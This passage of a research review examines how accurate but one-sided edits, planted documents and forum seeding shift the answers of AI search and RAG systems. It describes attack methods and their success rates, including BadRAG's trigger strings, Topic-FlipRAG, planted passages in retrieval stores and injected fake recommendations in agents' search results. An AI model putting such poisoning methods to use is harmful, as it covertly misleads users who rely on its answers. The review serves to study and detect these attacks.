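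The edits to the dam article would pass the tests for verifiable evidence and hidden commands. They would fail the disclosure test if the employee concealed the link to Kestow Power. Whether they pass the truth test depends on whether the deleted evaluation counts as a qualification, the kind of question a deniable edit leaves open.

### What rewriting a page achieves

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and ran the first large experiment on it. They built a benchmark of 10,000 queries and collected the top five Google results for each. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, such as adding quotations, adding statistics or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the query from the five pages. The main measure was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the rewritten page, with less weight for sentences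 later in the answer.

An unchanged page had an average share of 19.3 per cent. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of about 41 per cent, which is the source of the claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". Repeating keywords from the query, an old SEO trick, lowered the share to 17.7 per cent.

As Martinez points out, people often repeat the 40 per cent figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, but every page in the experiment was already among the five that the model received. Pages could also gain share only at each other's expense. Adding references raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115 per cent but lowered the top-ranked page's share by 30 per cent. The experiment did little to ensure that the added statistics and references were true, so some of the gain may have come from false material.

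The next large test found much less benefit from rewriting pages. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tried nine kinds of rewriting in six areas, including shopping, news and debate questions, with more than 1,900 queries, and measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. With GPT-4o-mini, three of the 54 combinations of method and area produced a significant improvement, all in product recommendation rather than question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. Adding statistics to a page about a debate question pushed its citation back by 0.8 places on average.

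The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than rewriting did. When Puerto and colleagues moved an unchanged page to the top of the list, its citation rose by 0.9 places for web questions, 1.5 for debates and 2.8 for retail products. The few rewriting methods that worked became less useful as more competitors adopted them.

The two experiments disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. A page can fill more of an answer without being the first one cited. Puerto and colleagues argue that the original scores also fell once adjusted for position. That is hard to reconcile with the scores Martinez reprints, where four of the five rewrites listed did better than the unchanged page on the position-adjusted measure. The newer models, longer lists of pages and different tasks in *C-SEO Bench* may explain the rest of the disagreement.

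Both experiments also left out the search step. Martinez describes a test by Kim and colleagues, SAGEO Arena, that included it and used 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9 per cent less likely to appear among the top 20 results and reduced its final citations by 6 per cent. A rewrite can therefore help a page that the model is already reading but still make the page less visible overall. Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect over time and across platforms on whether AI systems find a page or on what users do afterwards.

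The editor of the dam article doesn't need most of these techniques, because the page already ranks well. The experiments also measured only how much an answer uses a page or how early it cites the page, not the answer's slant. An answer could use more of the dam article while being harsher about the dam.

### Rewriting a page to help a party

*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) came closer to testing slant. Zhang and Xiao took questions about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election to Japan's House of Representatives, and gave three AI models a saved set of web pages for each question. The sets averaged about 9 pages for the United States and 63 for Japan. A language model rewrote one page, either with or without being told which party the rewrite should help. Zhang and Xiao then measured how often and at what length the answers discussed that party.

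Exposure rose significantly in 24 of 36 combinations of rewriting category, answering model and measure when the rewriting model was told which party to help, but in only 1 of 36 when it was not. The difference makes sense because 92 per cent of the US pages mentioned both major parties, so a general improvement to a page could help either party.

Two methods worked best overall. One reorganised the page and put more emphasis on key information, and the other brought forward whatever made the party distinctive. Both came with instructions to preserve the original facts, so in principle they resemble the reordered opening of the dam article, but applied to a whole page. Changing only the style had little effect.

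The effects were small. Emphasising what was distinctive about the Democrats raised their share of the words about parties by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, from starting shares of 50 to 57 per cent. Reorganising the page raised it by 0.3 to 1.1 points. For comparison, rerunning the models on unchanged pages moved some of the study's averages by as much as 1.4 points, and telling one of the models that the voter was a Democrat instead of a Republican made a difference of 11.6 points.

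Even this experiment counted hostile and friendly mentions equally, so it did not measure whether the answers became more favourable. Zhang and Xiao also leave checking the accuracy of the rewrites to future work. Rewriting a whole page for a party would alarm the editors of any busy wiki. The result suggests that when a model reads many pages, a partisan rewrite of one of them changes the answer only slightly. It does not show how changing a verb or removing a paragraph would affect the answer.

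### One editable page, many questions

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches and writes a long report from what it finds. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, found that running many searches often does not dilute the influence of any one page, because different searches on the same topic keep returning the same pages.

Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions formed 11 topic clusters, such as the best antivirus software or how to cancel an internet contract, and most questions in a cluster were rephrasings of one another. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the web addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, most of it on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. The researchers chose topics on which people value forum advice and manipulation could be profitable, so these figures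 do not describe web searches in general.

To find pages worth attacking, they calculated a recurrence score for each page u over the set of questions Q in a cluster:

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q)

A page that comes up for 8 of the 11 questions in a cluster has a recurrence of 0.73. When OmniThink did the research, one YouTube video comparing two vacuum cleaners came up for all 11 questions in its cluster, a recurrence of 1. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

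The attack was a simulation and changed nothing on the live web. Zhang and colleagues placed their own software between the agent and the search engine. For each agent and cluster, they picked the user-generated page that had come up most often. The software added about 13 words to that page's short extract in the search results, but only when the search engine returned the page. The added words recommended something invented, such as a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin.

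The results depend on whether the agent received the altered page (exposure), whether the report cited it (citation), and whether the report named the invented product or business (mention).

| Agent | Exposure, all runs | Citation, all runs | Mention, all runs | Mention, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
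| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Over all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports named the invented entity. In runs where the altered page came up, 38 to 51 per cent did, as the last column shows. The study's abstract gives this higher range as a share of the generated reports, without limiting it to those runs. The overall rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the conditional rate, so for Co-STORM it is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31 per cent.

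OmniThink was probably harder to manipulate because it passes on only the pieces of text whose embeddings lie closest to the subject of each part of the report. Altering three pages in each cluster instead of one raised the overall mention rate to between 33 and 46 per cent. In a harder test, the agents received entire Reddit threads, and up to three of these had about 130 words added at the end. The added text made up less than 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 per cent of all reports named the invented entity.

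Some topics were much easier to attack than others. STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in every report for which it had received the altered page, but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are more sceptical about unknown currencies. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page was never retrieved. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM received the altered text in 21.5 per cent of runs. It named a non-existent compound in 46.5 per cent of the reports for which it had received the text, or 10 per cent of all its reports.

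Zhang and colleagues also counted commercial agents' citations for the same 176 questions. User-generated content accounted for 12.1 per cent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers did not attack these agents, because that would have required posting falsehoods on the live web.

The exposure rates are the most useful part of the study for understanding slant. A page that comes up for most questions on a topic will probably still come up after a few words have changed, whether the new words are false or merely slanted. The mention rates are less useful because no other page discussed the invented restaurant, so the agents had nothing that contradicted the praise for it. For a real dam, other pages or the model's training could supply the missing criticism. Success is also harder to measure for a slanted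 edit. In the Cornell study, it meant that a report contained an invented name. A slanted edit adds no such name, so a researcher would have to compare the balance of many answers.

The attack also only added text. An outsider can add a comment to a Reddit thread but cannot delete someone else's, so they could not remove a critical study in the way Portland's subcontractors allegedly did from the AGRA article. Wikipedia does let outsiders remove text, but the study of the attack provides little evidence about Wikipedia. Together with four other platforms, it supplied only 6 to 9 per cent of the user-generated addresses that the agents retrieved.

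### Which sources AI search cites

AI search platforms rely heavily on a limited number of sites, but those sites differ between platforms. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and English-language platforms. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5 to 70.8 per cent of its citations. These top-20 lists had little in common, so an attacker who got a page cited on one platform could not count on getting it cited on the others.

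*Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems examined. It was cited for 49 per cent of queries to Search GPT and 28 per cent of Google queries that produced an AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary results.

Studies disagree about how often AI systems cite Reddit. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations that ranks it first across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and the search service Perplexity. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) cites company executives and outside studies that also place it among chatbots' most common sources. But in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), only 18 of 4,932 citations from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, or 0.4 per cent, pointed to Reddit. The models cited sites such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic much more often. The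 subject of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since people are more likely to want strangers' opinions on vacuum cleaners than on tax law. The choice of system also matters, as the gap between Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents shows.

Political answers draw on both editable and openly partisan pages. Zhang and Xiao found that user-generated content supplied up to 22.2 per cent of citations in answers about the Japanese election, depending on the system. Sites that publish their own material, such as those of parties and candidates, supplied 24.8 to 44.3 per cent, and independent institutions supplied no more than 3 per cent. Much of the one-sided material in these answers may therefore be open persuasion from a party's own website, which readers can recognise if they check the citation.

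*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) examined 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5 about 13 American and Japanese political parties. It rated every cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Answers about ruling parties relied more on sources that were easy to publish in than answers about the opposition did, while the user's political profile made little difference. However, citations may exaggerate the danger. An earlier version of this work, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), found that AI systems often cited such sources but reflected their content poorly.

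A cited page may also soon drop out of the answers. In the Japanese data, at most 8.8 per cent of the pages cited on any policy issue appeared every day of a collection period of a week or less. Zhang and Xiao found that pages lasted longer on settled topics than on current events. This favours someone who slants a reference article about an old dam over someone who slants a page about this week's news.

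### Firms that seed forums

Several firms have tried to get into AI answers by posting on forums. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were secretly filling the forum with posts meant for chatbots to pick up. The moderators now confine the two subjects to weekly discussion threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

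Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this material is false. If a seller paid a satisfied customer for an accurate account and ignored the dissatisfied ones, the account would be true but selective. A moderator could seldom distinguish it from the same words attributed to an invented customer, which would be false. The ban also removes honest discussion of the two subjects from the forum's ordinary posts.

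The sellers of these services are more open about them. 404 Media quotes one, RedRover, which advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts". Marketers who don't want to hide their promotion can buy advertisements on Reddit instead. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) describes tools that Reddit sells to help marketers decide where to place paid content. A seller could also easily mislead with true statements by publishing a page that compares products only on the features where its own product wins, but the best-documented recent cases involve forums.

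Liu and colleagues tested the covert service by paying a GEO vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic on five public platforms. The posts went up within 28 minutes, and one AI search platform cited one of the vendor's pages within an hour. In this single purchase, a post entered an AI answer for as little as $14. The test does not establish whether true but selective posts could shift an answer on a subject that thousands of other pages discuss, because the content was false and the invented topic had no competing pages.

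Vendors' success stories are weak evidence, because vendors choose which ones to publish and rarely report what would have happened without their help. Martinez describes a case, studied by Watanabe and Nakayashiki, in which a website optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits to the site from ChatGPT then rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unoptimised pages also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT itself was growing. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.8, though the increase could still have been due to chance under a cautious statistical test.

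## How far does true but one-sided material move AI answers and their readers?

Search optimisers want an AI system to use a page more, whereas someone with a cause wants its answers to favour one side. Since 2024, several groups of security researchers have tried to measure this slant by giving a RAG system accurate but one-sided documents, asking it contested questions, and checking which side its answers took. In nearly all of this work they planted whole documents, which is a much stronger intervention than the editor of the dam article could make.

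### Early attacks that needed a trigger

One attack in *BadRAG* (2024) used real news coverage hostile to a subject such as Donald Trump or TikTok. The researchers added ten passages of this coverage to a large store, making up 0.04 per cent of its contents. They also added text to the passages that was meaningless to a person but made the retriever select them whenever a question contained a trigger word. The share of GPT-4's answers that were negative rose from 0.22 to 72.0 per cent for questions about Trump, from 3.01 to 79.2 per cent for TikTok, and from zero to 29.7 per cent for Chinese people.

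When the researchers wrote hostile passages instead of selecting real ones, only 4.19 per cent of GPT-4's answers about Trump were negative. They think the model recognised the invented passages as malicious. This is one comparison, on one model and one subject, but it fits the idea that selected true passages can work where invented ones fail.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) targeted whole topics so that one attack would affect many related questions. They took one-sided documents from ProCon.org, which collects arguments on both sides of public controversies. They reworded the documents to fit the questions better and attached a short computer-generated string that raised them in the retriever's ranking. A language model then rated each answer 0 (against), 1 (neutral) or 2 (for). Answers moved by about 0.49 points on average, compared with about 0.24 without tampering.

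Any reader of a wiki would notice a string of near-random words. The next two studies did without one.

### A score for which way a text leans

Wu and Saxena wanted to measure lean without asking people to read thousands of passages. Their method starts with a set of passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints, called anchors. Since the anchors share a subject, the largest difference between their embeddings should be one of viewpoint. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the anchors are most spread out:

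u = the vector of length 1 that maximises Var(E·u)

where each row of the matrix E is the embedding of one anchor. Any other passage d then has a position along that direction, its polarization score:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

The bias of a passage, compared with some reference passage, is the distance between their scores:

ΔPS = |PS(d) − PS(d_ref)|

The calculation uses no labels, so it does not show which end of the axis is "for" and which is "against". The axis also might not track opinion. If half the anchors were chatty and half were formal, it might track style instead. To check, Wu and Saxena had another model, GPT-5.2, rate passages from 50 questions on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The rankings from the axis and from GPT-5.2 had an average correlation of 0.896, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a good match, but with a language model's judgement rather than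 people's.

For the attack, Wu and Saxena used 452 open-ended questions and a store of 4,662 real Wikipedia pages, about ten for each question. A language model wrote eight passages on each question from different viewpoints. The attacker picked the passages with the highest and lowest scores, then had the model write ten variations on each and told it to stay factual. An automated fact-checker rated the results at least as highly as the Wikipedia pages. Wu and Saxena then added one, five or ten passages from one side to the store, and the retriever gave the generator the five passages closest to the question.

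A few planted passages were enough to fill most of the results. A single one can fill at most one of the five places, or 20 per cent, and the measured share was 19 to 20 per cent, so the retriever selected it almost every time. Five planted passages filled 92 to 93 per cent of the places, and ten filled 97 to 98 per cent. Relevant Wikipedia pages filled 64 per cent of the places before the attack, 54 per cent after one planted passage, 6 or 7 per cent after five, and 1 or 2 per cent after ten.

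With five or ten planted passages, the generator read almost nothing else. Only the test with a single planted passage shows what happens when slanted material is mixed with honest pages.

The next table shows how far the answers shifted. In each pair, the first figure is for a push towards the low end of the axis and the second is for a push towards the high end. All figures are percentages of the baseline, which is how far the model's answers lay from zero, on average, before the attack.

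| Model | Baseline | 1 planted passage | 5 planted passages | 10 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.068 | 79% / 100% | 132% / 179% | 140% / 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.060 | 67% / 92% | 125% / 203% | 132% / 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.067 | 40% / 36% | 115% / 185% | 122% / 201% |

A shift of 203 per cent means that the average answer moved by 203 per cent of 0.060, or about 0.12 on the axis, not that twice as many answers took the attacker's side. The percentage is large partly because the baseline is small, and a larger percentage can represent a smaller movement. On another set of questions, HotpotQA, the baseline was only 0.013, and five planted passages pushed the answers towards the low end by 454 per cent of it, or 0.059. On the Wikipedia questions, the same push produced a shift of 125 per cent with the DeepSeek model, which is a larger movement of 0.075.

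Nobody knows how a movement of 0.12 affects a reader. Wu and Saxena acknowledge this and leave the question to future studies with people.

Comparisons within the study are safer because they use the same kind of score throughout. With the DeepSeek model, a single planted passage moved the average score of the five retrieved passages by 0.025 to 0.033 and the score of the answers by 0.040 to 0.055, so the answers moved further than their sources. A likely reason is that the attacker's model wrote the passage to answer that exact question, while the honest pages were long encyclopedia articles on broader subjects. An edited Wikipedia article would not have this advantage over the other retrieved pages.

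The models also differed in how far a single planted passage moved them. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the three, moved by 0.024 to 0.027, while the smaller two moved by 0.040 to 0.068. GPT-4.1 seems to have made better use of the honest pages as long as it had some. Wu and Saxena conclude that models are similarly vulnerable whatever their size, which is right for five or ten planted passages but not for one.

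Planted passages also had less effect when mixed with more honest ones. On a set of Reddit conversations, each with about 50 honest passages instead of ten, ten planted passages shifted the answers by no more than 0.01. The number of honest passages may not explain the whole difference, because the task also changed to writing the next reply in a conversation.

### Counting the answers on each side

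Yang and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, read each answer and labelled it as supporting the proposition in question (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average over all n valid answers:

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

This score is the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones, so +0.37 means that supporting answers lead by 37 percentage points. It excludes refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as neutral would make a system look balanced when it had only stopped answering. Yang and colleagues compared the labels for 50 answers with human-reviewed labels, and 45 matched.

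The 210 questions covered 42 controversies, with five questions on each. For each controversy, the researchers planted two, four, five or seven short documents, all on the same side, and the retriever passed the top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8. A language model had written the planted documents from arguments on ProCon.org. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents. They reviewed the ones they had first flagged and settled their disagreements, then judged that the sources supported every checkable claim in all 252 and that each document took the intended side.

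| Planted documents per controversy | Planted share | Score, planted documents in favour | Score, planted documents against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The effect grows steadily in both directions. When the store contained no planted documents, the answers already leaned slightly in favour, at +0.043, so that is a better baseline than zero. All eight scores differ from zero with 95 per cent confidence, but the range for two favourable documents, +0.014 to +0.215, includes +0.043. That result alone is therefore weak evidence of an effect, and the evidence at that level comes mainly from the difference between the two directions. There is little doubt about the effect at the highest level, where the answers moved by 0.33 one way and 0.37 the other. A movement of 0.33 would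 result if a third of the answers went from neutral to supportive, or if a sixth went from opposed to supportive.

The planted share is the planted documents' share of the ProCon documents on that controversy. The 294 documents planted at the highest level made up roughly half a per cent of the whole store, which held more than 50,000 documents, but far more than 18.9 per cent of what the model read. On average, 1.7 of the five documents that reached Claude were planted when the push was in favour, and 1.4 when it was against. So when about a third of the documents a model reads are planted to favour one side, its answers lean visibly to that side.

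Other generators behaved in much the same way at the highest level.

| Generator | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |

Gemma's answers hardly moved against the propositions, and the reason is unclear. Gemma also had more refused or blocked answers than the other models, up to 18 of 210, which makes its scores a little less reliable.

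The effect was probably enlarged by the instructions to the models, which were to use only the retrieved documents, to answer in three to five sentences, and not to say that the documents were insufficient. A model following these instructions cannot use what it learned in training, which might otherwise help correct an answer about the dam. Few commercial systems are likely to be so strict. The planted documents also suited the experiment unusually well. Each was an argument of 45 to 82 words with no other content, whereas an encyclopedia article on the same subject would mix its slant with dates, names and background.

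Even so, this study is the clearest evidence that accurate material can tilt an AI system's answers. It used current models, ordinary questions without trigger words, and documents that people had checked, and it pushed answers in both directions.

### A real campaign of edits

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the one study of an actual editing campaign and its effect on language models. It traces 125 edits, on 115 pages, by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. According to the paper, the edits are accurate, comply with Wikipedia's policies and have survived normal review. They are also one-sided, because the volunteers deliberately make animal welfare more prominent.

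The study concerns training, not retrieval. Wikipedia is part of nearly every large collection of text used to train language models, so an edit can shape a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, long before anyone asks a question. If the page is later corrected, a live search can find the new version, but a model already trained on the slanted one keeps what it learned until its developers train another.

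Brazilek and colleagues used three methods and asked two kinds of question about the same companies and people. Eighty questions were about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and ninety were about unrelated matters, such as how many stores it has.

The first method, TrackStar, compares gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on a piece of text would adjust the model's parameters. A Wikipedia section gets a high score for a question if training on either would adjust the parameters in similar directions. The researchers paired 36 of the group's sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and scored them with Llama 3.1 8B. By chance, the group's sections would take half of the top five places. They took 68.0 per cent for welfare questions and 51.7 per cent for the other questions.

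With the second method, MAGIC, the researchers estimated how much worse a model would predict a question if a given document had been missing from its training. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia, using five different orderings of the documents. In all five runs, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare questions came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would give.

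For the third, they trained one copy of the small model on the group's sections and another on the random chunks, then measured each copy's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on both kinds of text. Lower is better. On the animal welfare text, the copy trained on the group's sections scored 8.4 and the other copy 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model. In the paper's abstract, the researchers describe this as a test on held-out text, which is text the model had not seen in training. But according to the methods section, they tested each copy on the same two sets of sections they had used for training. If so, much of the improvement may come from memorization.

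Together these results show that text about animal welfare helps a model to predict text about animal welfare, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the campaign shapes models' values. In the second and third methods, the group's sections were compared with chunks of Wikipedia on unrelated subjects. A section in which a poultry company praised its own barns might have done just as well, since it would contain many of the same words. To study slant, the group's sections need to be compared with welfare text by other writers. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need such text to separate the effect of the group's framing from the effect of the topic.

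They also acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. They did not ask either copy of the model whether battery cages are cruel.

The paper also argues that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. It estimates that the greater volume of training data would weaken the effect by a factor of only two to five, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other sources repeat the same facts. But that estimate compares the original training of a small model with the original training of a large one. The researchers measured the effect after a short extra round of training in which the group's sections made up half of the documents. In the original training of a large commercial model, those sections would be a tiny fraction. The edits may have influenced such models, but these experiments give no estimate of how much.

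Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses that all its authors have ties to animal welfare research organisations. It recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a way to influence AI that takes few resources. This is a reason to rely more on the paper's measurements, which other people could repeat, than on its interpretation.

Not all the edits were small. In some articles the group's contribution made up most of the text, and most of the edits in the study added a recognisable passage on a new subject. The campaign is more like the charity paragraph in the dam article, though with the opposite purpose, than like a softened verb. The study shows that a handful of volunteers can get more than a hundred accurate additions that serve the same cause into Wikipedia and keep them there. The researchers did not examine due weight, which here means whether those additions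 give animal welfare more room than the sources do.

### What slanted truth does to people

A lean in an answer matters only if it reaches somebody's beliefs. Most of the evidence on that comes from settings without any AI.

Psychologists use the word "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mainly about negotiation. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passive. Someone who palters actively chooses true statements to create a false impression. By that definition, the charity paragraph is paltering. The deleted evaluation is closer to omission, although deleting something takes more effort than not mentioning it.

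The experiments involved more than 1,750 participants, according to Time, and in one, more than half of a group of executives at Harvard Business School admitted to paltering. In a working-paper version of the research, Rogers and colleagues (2014) reported that paltering can help negotiators claim more value from a deal.

One reason for caution about the data is that Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page was set up to record where the data in the paltering studies came from. Negotiation is also a poor match for an encyclopedia, since a negotiator, like Milgrom's buyer, knows that the other side wants something.

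The best evidence on scale comes from Facebook during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared the damage done by false stories with that done by misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged. They tested how such material affects the intention to get vaccinated in experiments with 18,725 people. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook, and weighted each link's effect by the number of people who had seen it.

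Individually, the flagged stories did more harm, but they did far less in total because so few people saw them. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones, a 46-fold difference. One typical unflagged story, a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination, had an enormous audience. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes Watts as complaining that earlier research had almost universally overlooked information that is "merely biased".

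These figures are modelled estimates of what people intended, not counts of missed vaccinations. Unflagged content is also not always true, since fact-checkers miss things. But for AI systems too, the total effect of a piece of content is its effect on each reader multiplied by the number of readers. A slanted reference page may persuade each person only slightly, but if AI systems use it to answer a common question, it could have a very large audience.

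Experiments on search engines come closer to the reordered opening of the dam article, because they change only the order of accurate material. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Everyone had access to the same search results about the candidates, but the results favouring one candidate appeared at the top for some people and at the bottom for others. The researchers concluded that a biased ranking could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and that the bias could be hidden from most people. In the first experiments, Americans read about an Australian election, on which few of them are likely to have had firm views. People who already know something about a dam would presumably be harder to sway.

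An AI assistant can shift opinions as well. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The assistant was suggesting opinions, though, which is more direct than answering a question from selected facts.

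Gong and colleagues studied how altered documents affect both an AI system's answers and the people who read them. They split 54 students into two groups of 27. One group used a RAG system with clean documents, and the other used a RAG system with documents altered by the attack. Both groups asked questions on two subjects, in three rounds for each, and then rated their own views on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for).

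| Question | Direction of the attack | Clean group | Attacked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Each difference is about one step on the seven-point scale. That is a large difference after three rounds of questions, and with groups this small, some of it may be due to luck or to the students' prior opinions. The trial measured opinions only once, immediately after the session, so it is unclear whether they lasted. The documents had also been altered using the full attack, including the trigger. The trial is useful as a demonstration that a slant can pass from a document to a reader, but the 0.16 figure should not be applied to other cases.

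### From planted documents to small edits

No published experiment appears to have compared a RAG system's answers before and after a series of small, accurate edits to a reference page, though several have come close in different ways.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) built its test material by having a language model find the smallest set of replacements that would make a document contain a wrong answer to a question. The edited pages look almost untouched but contain a falsehood. Zhang and Xiao's partisan rewrites of election pages were meant to be accurate, but their changes were not small.

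*Topic-FlipRAG* includes what is probably the closest thing to a test of modest edits. To see which part of their attack had more effect, Gong and colleagues ran it without the computer-generated string, leaving only the rewording. They had limited the rewording to roughly a fifth of each document and required it to stay close to the original meaning. The rewording alone raised the chosen side's share of the top three results from 42.8 to 51.1 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the full attack. On the scale from 0 to 2, the two models' answers moved by 0.10 and 0.15 points more than they did with no tampering, compared with 0.37 and 0.32 more under the full attack.

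Without the string, the edits still had an effect, but it was less than half as large. This result doesn't answer the question about the dam, because the documents were already one-sided and the rewording was designed to make the retriever more likely to choose them while keeping them exactly as one-sided. The edits changed which documents the model read, whereas an editor who softens a verb changes the slant of a page the model was going to read anyway. A fifth of a Wikipedia article is also a lot of text to change without anyone noticing.

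Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how far deniable edits would move an answer. At their highest level, Claude read 1.7 planted documents in favour of a proposition and the stance score rose by 0.33, or about 0.19 per document. In the other direction, the shift was about 0.26 per document. If a set of deniable edits took one of the five pages a tenth of the way from neutral to completely one-sided, and the effect shrank in proportion, the score would move by 0.02 or 0.03. Each of Yang and colleagues' scores is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so an experiment like theirs would very probably miss a shift that small.

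A shift of 0.02 could still be useful to an attacker if it applied to every answer on a subject for four years. But proportionality is only a guess. When a model summarises five sources, a slight tilt in one of them might not affect the summary at all.

For a deletion, the error could go the other way. If the dam article was the only retrieved page that mentioned the university's evaluation, deleting that paragraph removes the fall in families' incomes from the answer completely. Planting documents cannot imitate this, because an added document can push another page out of the top five but cannot remove a fact from it. A stance score could also miss the deletion, since the answer might remain neutral in tone and a judge scoring it for or against the dam might give it the same zero as before. To detect a deletion, a researcher would have to list the facts that a fair answer ought to contain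 and count how many are still there.

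## Can a detector find slant in an edit, a page or a campaign?

Listing the facts that a fair answer ought to contain takes hours, even for a single article about a dam. That is much too slow for Wikipedia, which receives about 16 page edits a second, according to *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023). A practical defence would need software that picks out suspicious material for people to examine. Most research on such software concerns single sentences and single edits, which are easy to label and test. But most of the evidence of a campaign of deniable edits is in what a page no longer contains and in what one actor's edits have in common.

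### Claims

Wu and Saxena ran both the planted and the honest passages in their experiment through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker that labels each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It labelled about 70 per cent of the sentences in each kind of passage as lacking enough information, partly because many sentences make no checkable claim. Of the remaining sentences, it labelled 63 per cent as supported in the honest passages, compared with 73 per cent in passages planted to push towards one end of the axis and 79 per cent in those planted to push towards the other.

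A filter that used these labels would therefore remove honest pages before slanted ones. Wu and Saxena attribute some of the refuted sentences to the method, since a sentence that is true in its passage can look false on its own, and some to mistakes by the tool. Even a perfect fact-checker could not separate an accurate honest passage from an accurate slanted one, because it would support every checkable sentence in both. It would also pass the edited article about the Kestow Dam, which contains nothing false.

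### Wording

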